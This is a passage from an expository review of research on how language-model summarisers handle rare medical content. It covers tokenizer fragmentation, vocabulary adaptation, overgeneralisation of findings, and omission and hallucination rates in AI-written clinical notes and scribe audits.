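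A larger vocabulary reduces this fragmentation but doesn't eliminate it. Llama 2, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, splits "cardiomyopathy" into six pieces. Llama 3.1, with about 128,000, still splits it into four: "card", "i", "omy" and "opathy". *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization* (Balde, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and also reports that Llama 3.1 uses an average of 1.07 tokens per word for news and 1.21 for medical abstracts.

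Researchers tested whether fragmentation, the splitting of words into several tokens, makes summaries worse. Each test case consisted of a medical question, one or more research abstracts (or excerpts from them) and a reference summary that answered the question. The researchers calculated the average score over all cases and also scored the hardest tenth separately, which they chose in several ways. One group was the 10% of cases whose reference summaries had the highest share of medical words that the tokenizer splits more than three times. They chose a second group by applying the same measure to the source text. Another group had the most words in the reference summary that do not occur in the source.

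The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on EBM, a dataset about evidence-based medicine. EBM has 424 test cases, so each tenth contains only about 42.

| EBM cases | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| All | 20.04 |
| Most fragmented words in the source | 15.79 |
| Most fragmented words in the reference summary | 14.54 |
| Most reference words absent from the source | 11.37 |

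ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order, so it can't show whether the low-scoring summaries were bad. The lowest figure is the least informative because it covers reference words that are absent from the source. A summariser that keeps to the source is unlikely to produce them, so even a faithful summary is likely to score badly. The figures for fragmented words are also ambiguous, because "a disease of the heart muscle" matches "cardiomyopathy" no better than the name of the wrong disease does.

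### Giving the model new words

If fragmentation is the problem, an obvious remedy is vocabulary adaptation, which gives the model whole tokens for medical words. Balde and colleagues added such tokens, set each new embedding to the average of the embeddings of the word's old pieces, and trained the model further on 20,000 research abstracts to teach it to use them.

Medical experts compared summaries by the original and adapted models for 30 cases with many fragmented words. They judged 83% of the original model's summaries faithful, and 93% of the adapted model's. If each percentage is out of 30 summaries, the difference is three summaries.

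The adapted model had also been trained on more medical text than the original, which alone could explain the improvement. Balde and colleagues controlled for this in the ROUGE scores with a model that had the same further training but kept the old vocabulary. On the EBM cases with the most fragmented reference summaries, the original model scored 14.54, the control 17.15 and the best adapted model 17.17, so almost all of the gain came from the extra training on medical text.

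Other datasets and models gave different results. On one version of BioASQ, another medical dataset, the best adapted model beat the control by about 3 points or more under each of two training schedules. With Mistral 7B, an older open model, vocabulary adaptation beat both the original and the control in only 1 of 12 comparisons. Groups of about 50 cases probably produce a good deal of random variation, so any one of these numbers is weak evidence.

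*Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (Balde, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, offers a fairer test. It compares the fragmented cases with random ones and includes GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from 2025. The table shows ROUGE-L scores without vocabulary adaptation.

| Dataset and model | Random cases | Fragmented source | Fragmented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical case reports, GPT-5-mini | 21.80 | 23.95 | 22.65 |
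| Clinical case reports, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.03 | 24.39 | 21.33 |
| Patients' questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.81 | 50.06 | 48.54 |
| EBM, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.31 | 17.75 | 15.90 |

GPT-5-mini scored higher on both groups of fragmented case reports than on random ones. Llama 3.1 did the same on one group of case reports and on both groups of patients' questions. These clinical results do not support the paper's claim that models without vocabulary adaptation degrade noticeably when the source is fragmented.

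Shorter reference summaries may explain the drop on EBM. They averaged 92 tokens for random cases and 53 for cases with fragmented references, while the prompt allowed up to 100 words for both. ROUGE-L penalises a summary for being longer than its reference. A 100-word summary that contained all of a 90-word reference in the right order would score about 95 out of 100, but with a 50-word reference it could score no more than 67. In the other two datasets, the lengths differed much less (150 against 137 tokens for case reports, and 13 against 15 for patients' questions), and the scores mostly held up. These few averages don't prove that length is responsible, but they are a reason to doubt that fragmentation caused all of the EBM drop in the 2025 paper.

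The follow-up also repeats the comparison between vocabulary adaptation and further training alone, this time with 100 million tokens of medical text. On case reports with fragmented sources, Llama 3.1 scored 26.68 with the new vocabulary and 26.29 without it. On those with fragmented references, it scored 23.65 with the new vocabulary and 23.92 without it. The adapted models needed 35–55% less training to reach their best performance.

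Human raters nevertheless preferred the summaries from the models with adapted vocabularies, giving them 4.57 out of 5 for factual consistency, against 4.25 for those from models given only further training. Both sets of models were trained on the same text, so this is better evidence than the 2025 expert study that the vocabulary itself improves faithfulness, but the raters saw only 20 pairs of summaries. GPT-5-mini's lower ROUGE scores are weaker evidence still. Balde and colleagues take them as a sign that even larger models need vocabulary adaptation, but the prompts for their own models included an example summary and GPT-5-mini's did not, so the gap may partly reflect style.

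### Is the splitting itself to blame?

Tokenizers tend to split words that are rare, so a model may do badly on split words simply because its training data contained too few examples of them. Testing whether splitting itself does harm would require changing how a word is split while keeping everything else the same.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and fed them to the model in two pieces. Given "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same next words as for the whole token, such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The word was equally familiar both times, so the split must have caused the failure.

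The model was more likely to predict the same next token for a split word as for the whole word when its internal representations of the two matched closely. Among the fifth of split words with the closest match, its top prediction was the same 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the fifth with the poorest match.

The model usually recombines the pieces of a split word early, in two steps. Attention first carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network in the same layer then combines the two. Busigin and Pinter established this by activation patching, copying internal numbers from one run of a model into another. The model correctly assembles "po" and "or" into "poor", for example, but does badly with "err" and "or". Copying the output of attention at the second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run pushed the result towards "poor". Over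 6,409 such pairs, this closed an average of 53% of the gap between the two runs.

When two words shared their first piece, as "fo-lder" and "fo-od" do, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the feed-forward network's output closed 53% of the gap. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models examined. In Llama 2, the repair was mostly complete by the third of 32 layers for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words. Given one clearly successful repair and one clear failure, a simple measurement at the third layer ranked them correctly 94% of the time.

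These splits are artificial, however. A tokenizer would not normally split "error" into "err" and "or", so the model had little chance to learn that combination. "Icatibant" is normally split into the same pieces when it follows a space, and anything a model has learned about the drug came from those pieces. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't test such words, because there is no whole token to compare them with.

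Mehta and colleagues examined words that have no token of their own, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025. They copied the internal state at one of a word's pieces into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat the word, then checked whether it did. In their example, "Layla" is split into "L", "ay" and "la". The model has formed "Lay" by the first layer and the full name by the fifth. Models evidently recognise many more words than their vocabularies contain, so splitting a word into pieces does not necessarily prevent a model from recognising it.

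Rarity also does harm on its own, whether a model keeps every word whole or splits every word into pieces. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, reports that a language model with a separate token for every word did no better than chance on a test of word meaning when the words had occurred only once in its training data. Models that read single characters also did much worse on the meaning of rare words than of frequent ones, but only slightly worse on grammar.

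A test of word puzzles with spelling constraints supports the same conclusion. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the success of Qwen models on 2,007 words with the number of tokens in each. With word length held constant, the correlation was −0.004, practically zero. The correlation between success and word length, with the number of tokens held constant, was −0.399. Spelling is very different from summarising, and the number of tokens did matter a little for words of five or six letters, but if splitting words into tokens did heavy damage, it should have been visible here.

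Some evidence, however, suggests that splitting words does hurt performance. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on inputs in which the tokenizer split no words, and that replacing a split word with a synonym sometimes helped. But a synonym with its own token is usually a more common word, so the replacement changes the word's rarity as well as whether it is split. Typing errors are a better test because they can split a word the model knows well. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens were more vulnerable to errors such as "doctro" for "doctor", which turn a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. The misspelling itself may cause part of that harm.

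Splitting could also matter when a model writes a rare word. As Balde and colleagues argue, the model must predict every piece correctly, and errors compound. The later pieces are often easy to predict, though, so the added risk can be small. If a model gives the first piece of a drug name a probability of 0.5 and each of three further pieces a probability of 0.99, it writes the name correctly about 49% of the time, compared with 50% if the name were a single token with a probability of 0.5. The risk is greater for a name that rarely appeared in the training data, because the model may switch to a more common ending partway through and write the name of a different drug or one that does not exist.

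Fragmentation probably makes some failures worse, especially when the pieces are unfamiliar, but lack of exposure to rare words seems to be the larger cause. If so, adding a token for "icatibant" would help little unless the model were also trained on more text about the drug. Adding tokens would not help with "None of them helped", because those four words almost certainly have tokens already.

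## How often do current systems lose or change rare content?

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that large language models (LLMs) have not solved summarisation. If they have, the failures described so far may seldom matter in practice, and the paper first sets out the evidence for that view. Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred LLM summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. Because poor human summaries could explain such a result, Zhang and colleagues (2024, not the survey cited earlier) collected new summaries of news articles from professional freelancers. Judges rated the LLM summaries about as good. Other researchers counted fewer hallucinations in LLM summaries than in human ones.

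*SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific papers, reports similar results from comparing very short summaries with fuller ones. For every model tested, from those with 7 or 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion, fewer than 0.4% of the comparisons showed a contradiction. In more than 89%, one text followed from the other. The remaining comparisons, fewer than 11%, showed neither, and an overstatement or an invented detail would usually fall in this group.

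### The reply

Liu and colleagues tested newer models on harder material, comparing one human summary of each document with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Their five datasets included very long documents, groups of documents, scientific papers rewritten as news, and European legal texts in 24 languages. Three crowd workers read the six summaries of each document without knowing which was human. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

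The human summary won 66% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the model. It led by 0.17 to 0.51 points in informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were ahead by 0.13 to 0.25 points in coherence. When the five models judged each other's summaries against the human ones, they favoured the human ones even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Freshly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training, had a larger lead in informativeness and faithfulness on every dataset.

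Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the opposite because people who give a single overall preference reward fluent writing and overlook missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because the win rates in their own study also come from overall rankings. Harder documents and better human summaries may account for some of the difference.

They also checked individual claims against outside knowledge, and the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. This check is more lenient than the definition of hallucination used here, since it accepts true statements that the source doesn't support. When they used only the source, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one of the five datasets, the science news. The source-only check is the one that matters for a medical letter, because general reference works don't record whether Mrs K. carries an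 adrenaline auto-injector.

This is good evidence that 2026 models had not overtaken careful human writers. It is weaker evidence about rare content, because each rating covers a whole summary. A fluent summary that omits only the warning against ACE inhibitors might be rated almost as highly as one that includes it.

### Differences between domains and between attempts

Scores for separate kinds of error are more useful than an overall rating. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, took 25 documents from each of six domains: news, government reports, medical literature, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. They tested two older fine-tuned models and six LLMs, all from 2024. Human annotators supplied the judgements behind three scores:

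- Faithfulness is the percentage of summary sentences without a factual error.
- Completeness is the percentage of the document's key facts that a reader can infer from the summary.
- Conciseness is the percentage of summary sentences that convey a key fact.

The table gives the averages for the English documents.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |
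| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 54.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0 | 50.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0 | 37.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 39.2 | 81.3 |

These models mostly wrote true sentences but left out about half of the key facts or more. A completeness of 50% is not necessarily a failure, because the list of key facts may be longer than a good summary could hold. Readers would want to know which facts were left out, but the score gives every key fact the same weight.

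The list of key facts may also leave out unusual ones. Min and colleagues first identified the five to seven kinds of information that recurred in human summaries in each domain, such as prices in bookings and treatments in medical papers. GPT-4o then proposed key facts, and the researchers discarded any that fitted none of these categories. This is a sensible way to adapt a test to its domain, but an important fact of a kind that rarely appears in summaries would not count.

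Min and colleagues found that patterns of performance varied by domain, as did the reliability of the scores. Annotators' agreement about faithfulness was 0.67 for news summaries and 0.46 for medical literature, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means less in medicine than in news. When the researchers translated the same documents into Chinese, Llama 3.1's completeness fell from 39% to 25%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's hardly changed.

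A summariser can also produce a different summary of the same text each time, because most systems pick words partly at random. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same prompt and settings. They scored each summary with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how close it is in meaning to a reference summary. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

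Their stability coefficient is 1 minus the largest difference between any two scores, so this article would get 0.70. A collection's coefficient is that of its least stable document. They applied the method to more than 28,000 summaries from three models across three genres, and found that the models differed by a statistically significant amount in how much their summaries varied.

The coefficient is deliberately pessimistic, and it tends to fall as testers generate more summaries, because each new one can widen the range but never narrow it. It also doesn't show what changed. Two summaries of Mrs K.'s letter might get the same score even if one omits the date and the other omits icatibant. Still, most benchmarks use one summary per document, so they can easily miss occasional losses. If a summariser keeps the warning about ACE inhibitors in nine attempts out of ten, a single test will probably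 find nothing wrong.

### When "worked in this trial" becomes "works"

A scientific paper may report that a drug worked in certain patients at a certain dose, while a summary of it may say only that the drug works. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this kind of lost detail in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs, 4,300 based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. The abstracts and articles came from leading medical and general science journals. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B, Claude 2 and six others tested in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

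Two coders read the conclusions of every original and every summary. They marked a text as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without any quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such a sentence a generic.
- It stated a result in the present tense, as true in general, where the past tense would have confined it to the study.
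- It recommended an action.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 summarised all 100 with a simple prompt, 89 of its summaries had one. Peters and Chin-Yee count the difference, 69%, as overgeneralisation. The table gives this figure for the four newer models they tested with both a simple prompt and one that asked for accuracy.

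| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% comes from the first three rows. These are net figures, so a summary that narrows a broad claim cancels one that broadens a narrow claim. Counting only summaries that added a generalisation gives a similar range for those three models, 29–73%. The summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Most newer models did worse than the older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception.

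The accuracy prompt, which included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant. The prompt seems to have helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so asking for accuracy may not always backfire.

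For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones written for doctors by the experts of *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is when the event is common. LLaMA 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but the share of generalised conclusions in the medical group rose less than fivefold, from 20% to 89%. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that other human writers may be less careful than these experts. University press offices, for example, have reasons to exaggerate.

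Overgeneralisations vary in severity. The coding includes some changes that few readers would mind, such as writing that coffee "does not" increase extra heartbeats where the abstract had "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claim was true. Other cases are plainly worse. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at two stated doses and without an effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a claim that the drug is an effective and safe option for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

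### Is a dropped qualifier a lost rare case?

Like "None of them helped" in Mrs K.'s letter, "through 26 weeks" is a short phrase that occurs once and limits everything around it. A summary that omits either phrase still reads well and resembles many other statements about the subject.

But the qualifiers in these abstracts were common ones. Medical abstracts routinely specify the patients, the dose and the duration, and top medical journals prefer the past tense. A model that imitated the most common kind of medical abstract would have kept all of this. If a prior explains the changes, it must come from somewhere else, perhaps popular science writing.

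Other explanations don't involve rarity. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to produce them. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), LLMs rated generic scientific claims more highly than laypeople and experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents did not. If a model treats "the drug helped these patients" and "the drug helps patients" as nearly equivalent, there is no reason for it to produce the longer version. To show that rarity matters, an experiment would have to compare common and uncommon qualifiers of equal importance in otherwise similar texts.

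Some qualifiers disappear before a summariser is involved. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one LLM judged how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, it usually rated the statement as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Even a faithful summary of such an abstract would be overconfident. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation papers also overgeneralise, presenting a finding about particular models as a claim about AI in general.

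That is a good reason not to extend the 2025 percentages to later models. The nearest follow-up on current systems, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), studies a different task. It examines long research reports that seven systems wrote from many online sources, and defines smoothing as drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents support. For example, one report judged one way of generating images more promising than another. A paper it cited found that the favoured method won in human ratings, but the same paper also included a test that the method lost.

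To measure smoothing, the researchers had one LLM agent collect evidence for each conclusion and another look for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For each of four sets of questions, the table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
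|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Severe smoothing, a score of 4 or 5, was much less common, affecting 1–3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions and 22–35% of Gemini's. 2026 systems clearly still overstate findings, but the study can't show whether the rate for a single abstract has risen or fallen since 2025. It looked only at conclusions, which are the sentences most likely to overstate, and the scores depend on an LLM's judgement. Some of the overstatement may also come from how the systems search. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it couldn't preserve qualifiers on the pages it hadn't read.

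### Counting errors in medical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues counted errors sentence by sentence in 450 notes that an LLM had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Fifty doctors checked the notes. The transcripts came from PriMock57, a set of 57 recordings of real clinicians talking to actors playing patients. The study appeared in May 2025, so it tested models from that time or earlier.

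Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained clinically relevant content that the note omitted. These percentages have different denominators, so they understate how much more common omissions were. On average, there were about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones per note, a ninefold difference. The doctors classed 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. There were roughly two major omissions for every three notes.

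A rate per sentence can also make a system seem safer than a rate per note does. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations had been scattered randomly, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one.

The totals combine 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 consultations. One prompt led to 24 major omissions, and a revised version led to 10. A procedure that first broke the transcript into separate facts led to 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 major hallucinations for the first prompt. The 1.47% and 3.45% rates are therefore averages over good and bad designs, and the rates for any particular product may differ.

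Omissions are prominent in other clinical studies too. Williams and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They found that 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information, according to a later paper by Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026). Williams and colleagues report that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but this average doesn't show how harmful the worst errors could be.

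Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on a tool that summarises patients' records. Their paper is from January 2026, but the tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Among 147 summaries with written comments, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information 5 times. They may well have overlooked other omissions, since a reader has to know the record to notice what is absent. Some information was lost because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, which in some cases restricted it to a few notes.

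One of the five errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was "severe" in the cardiologist's note and "moderate" in the summary, though the paper's discussion reverses the two grades. It looks like the tool replaced an extreme value with a more ordinary one. However, the physician added that the note also reviewed earlier heart scans, so the tool may instead have picked up an older grade from the same record.

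### Errors towards the typical, and away from it

If the prior caused most errors, the errors should tend to make unusual cases look more ordinary. The evidence from reports of thrombectomies, operations that remove a clot from a blood vessel in the brain, is mixed. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models, including small ones such as Mistral 7B and BioMistral 7B. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and misnaming the reopened vessel accounted for 31%.

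"Left" and "right" are very common words, so rarity does not explain the largest group of errors. The researchers suggest that a model combines sides and vessel names wrongly because these reports repeat them so often. Rare words are more likely to explain errors in the vessel names, because there are many possible segments, with labels such as M1, A1 and P2. For example, Mistral 7B named an artery and a segment that the report did not mention.

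Other errors do replace what was said with something more typical. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) examined summaries of 31 calls about patients with heart attacks. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when a doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. In another case, the model combined a history of liver disease with the patient's confusion and added a diagnosis nobody had mentioned, hepatic encephalopathy. A doctor might make the same inference, but a reader of the summary would think the referring doctor had established the diagnosis.

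Summarisers can also add typical content from the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Llama 3.3 70B summarised interviews about experiences that might be early signs of psychosis. Experts checked a random tenth of its reports and found invented statements that affected the scoring in 2.7% of them. Most of these statements claimed that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life, which the patients hadn't said but the scoring instructions in the prompt discussed. The study is still one of the more encouraging ones, because such interviews are full of unusual experiences and 93.3% of the reports represented them fully. None omitted a safety concern.

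The largest recent source of examples is *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial medical scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues. They ran 142 consultations through the products in June and August 2026 and obtained 565 notes. They used all 57 consultations from PriMock57, 45 from an American collection and 40 they wrote themselves. Claude Opus 5 searched every note for candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each important candidate, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived.

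These affected 177 notes, or 31.3%. The scribes had no patient record to draw on, which may have led them to invent names and dates that a hospital system would have supplied. Without invented names and dates, the figure is 24.8%. The table shows some of the groups of findings. Several findings can refer to the same error, so the number of consultations is a better guide to how widespread a problem was.

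| What went wrong in the note | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or misstated | 111 | 33 |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | 34 |
| Stated working diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 |
| Physical examination reported after a remote consultation | 42 | 10 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 |

The errors in the last three rows all make a consultation look more typical than it was. Most notes of a visit include a physical examination, so a scribe that has learned from them may write one even for a telephone call. In one such call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the rash. In the last row, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist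 brace, but two of the products recorded the thumb splint.

Only some of the wrong drug names fit this pattern. One scribe replaced Cetraben (a skin moisturiser) with a more common name, cetirizine (an antihistamine), but it also replaced ibuprofen with a less common one, nifedipine (a blood-pressure drug). The scribe worked from audio, so both errors may have come from speech recognition, which has particular difficulty with accents and speech impairments.

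### How much does the rate depend on who is counting?

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on their method. For a fifth of the notes, they had the same model review the same candidate errors twice, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

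Two clinicians, one of them an author, judged separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 verified findings. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors. The strict standard may miss many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

This makes comparisons between studies risky. Omissions were 23% of the errors in this audit and between 54% and 86% in four earlier ones that used human reviewers. Much of the apparent shift from omission to invention could come from differences in how the studies counted errors. In another study that counted affected notes, as Fox and colleagues did, physicians found omissions in 18% of their own AI-drafted notes, close to the 15.4% in this audit.

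### The missing figures for rare diseases

The clinical studies above sort errors by type, severity, prompt or product, but give no separate error rate for rare diagnoses or for common diseases with unusual symptoms. Published evaluations of summaries that do so appear to be very scarce. Fox and colleagues come closest to dividing their material by difficulty, because they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of the consultations they wrote. Of the resulting notes, 18.3% contained a verified error, compared with 43.4% of those from the recorded PriMock57 conversations. The planted details were evidently less of a problem than whatever is in the recorded conversations, but neither group represents rare diseases.

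Researchers have studied LLMs and rare diseases, but not to find out how often summaries lose or change rare content. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* compared profiles that LLMs wrote from memory with those in Orphanet, a reference database of 10,892 rare conditions. The profiles matched about equally well whatever the disease's prevalence. That is mildly encouraging, but every disease in the comparison was rare, and the LLMs were recalling general knowledge, not working from a patient's record. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used patients' admission records but scored the diagnosis. In *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, two experts rated LLM-written profiles of four diseases, partly on whether the profiles captured what distinguishes each disease from others. The same kind of rating would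 suit summaries of patients' letters very well.

An overall error rate cannot replace one measured on rare cases because, like an average training loss, it can hide failures on them. If 11 of the 565 notes in the scribe audit, about 2%, concerned a rare disease, the published error rate could be 31.3% whether all 11 contained an error or none did.

Two of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written notes, by Asgari et al. and Fox et al., both use PriMock57, which contains only 57 conversations. Hereditary angioedema is so rare that a test of that size will almost certainly not include a case unless someone deliberately adds a patient like Mrs K.

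## What happens when the wording or the speaker is unusual?

Dr Hale's colleague might have reported the same facts about Mrs K. in quite different words. A good summariser should produce much the same summary from either letter. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, tested this by rewording only the sentences that matter most:

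1. For each sentence of the human-written reference summary, they found the article sentence most similar to it, using a measure that counts shared words and gives distinctive ones more weight.
2. Llama 2 13B rewrote that article sentence in other words.
3. The researchers put the new sentence back and left the rest of the article alone.
4. A model summarised both versions, and the researchers scored each summary against the reference.

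All four models date from 2023. The researchers used XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit posts and a set of 1,000 news articles. Each table cell gives the percentage change in ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, followed by the percentage change in BERTScore.

| Dataset | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly v2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | −21.2 / −0.3 | −23.7 / −0.7 | −31.7 / −5.8 | −27.7 / −0.5 |
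| XSum | −8.1 / −0.1 | +13.0 / +0.3 | −3.6 / −0.5 | −13.9 / 0.0 |
| News | −28.4 / −0.1 | −37.0 / −0.7 | −50.3 / −7.1 | −19.4 / +0.5 |
| Reddit | −13.1 / −0.1 | −24.1 / −0.8 | −13.2 / −18.8 | −13.9 / +2.1 |

The ROUGE-2 losses look severe and are too large to be noise. When the researchers gave the models the same article twice, the three open models' scores changed by less than 1%, and GPT-3.5's by at most 3.4%.

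But the method itself causes some of the drop in ROUGE, because it changes words in the sentences that share the most words with the reference. In one article, Llama 2 changed "the deadly virus" to "the fatal infection", and ROUGE doesn't count synonyms as matches. BERTScore, which compares meanings, barely changed for any model except Dolly. A small average change doesn't rule out a few badly damaged summaries, but it doesn't suggest widespread damage.

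Human ratings show the same pattern. Student annotators judged summaries for eight combinations of model and dataset. On average, faithfulness was 0.78 out of 1 both before and after the rewording, and the rating for choosing important content fell only from 3.27 to 3.12 out of 5. The content rating fell more for GPT-3.5 on XSum, from 4.38 to 3.72, even though its ROUGE scores on that dataset rose.

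Some of the rewording also changed the facts. An 18-year-old Reddit user described something that had happened five years earlier, but in Llama 2's version the user was 18 at the time. In another post, "my 5th period isn't the greatest" became the more conventional "My fifth period is not particularly outstanding." The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to rewording in general, and provides little evidence about private shorthand, slang or dialect. The altered riddles described earlier kept familiar wording but changed the meaning, and even 2026 models did much worse on them.

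### From sound to summary

Speech adds a stage at which things can go wrong. A medical scribe usually starts with automatic speech recognition, which turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. Researchers usually score the transcript by its word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words the person said. Every error has the same weight, so writing "a" for "the" counts as much as writing the wrong drug name.

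A rare drug name can reach the note in two ways. The recogniser may get it right, with probability *a*, and the summariser may then keep it, with probability *k*. Or the recogniser may get it wrong and the summariser may repair it from context, with probability *r*:

$$P(\text{correct in note}) = a\,k + (1-a)\,r$$

If *a* is 0.8, *k* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.1, the name is correct in 78% of notes. A better summariser can raise *k* to 1, but that only brings the total to 82%, because most of the remaining errors occur before the text reaches the summariser.

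Errors are easiest to fix when they are obvious. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", which any dentist would question. Writing "upper left canine" for "upper right canine" is much worse, because the sentence still makes sense. The paper adds that correcting a transcript's grammar can make clinicians trust it too much.

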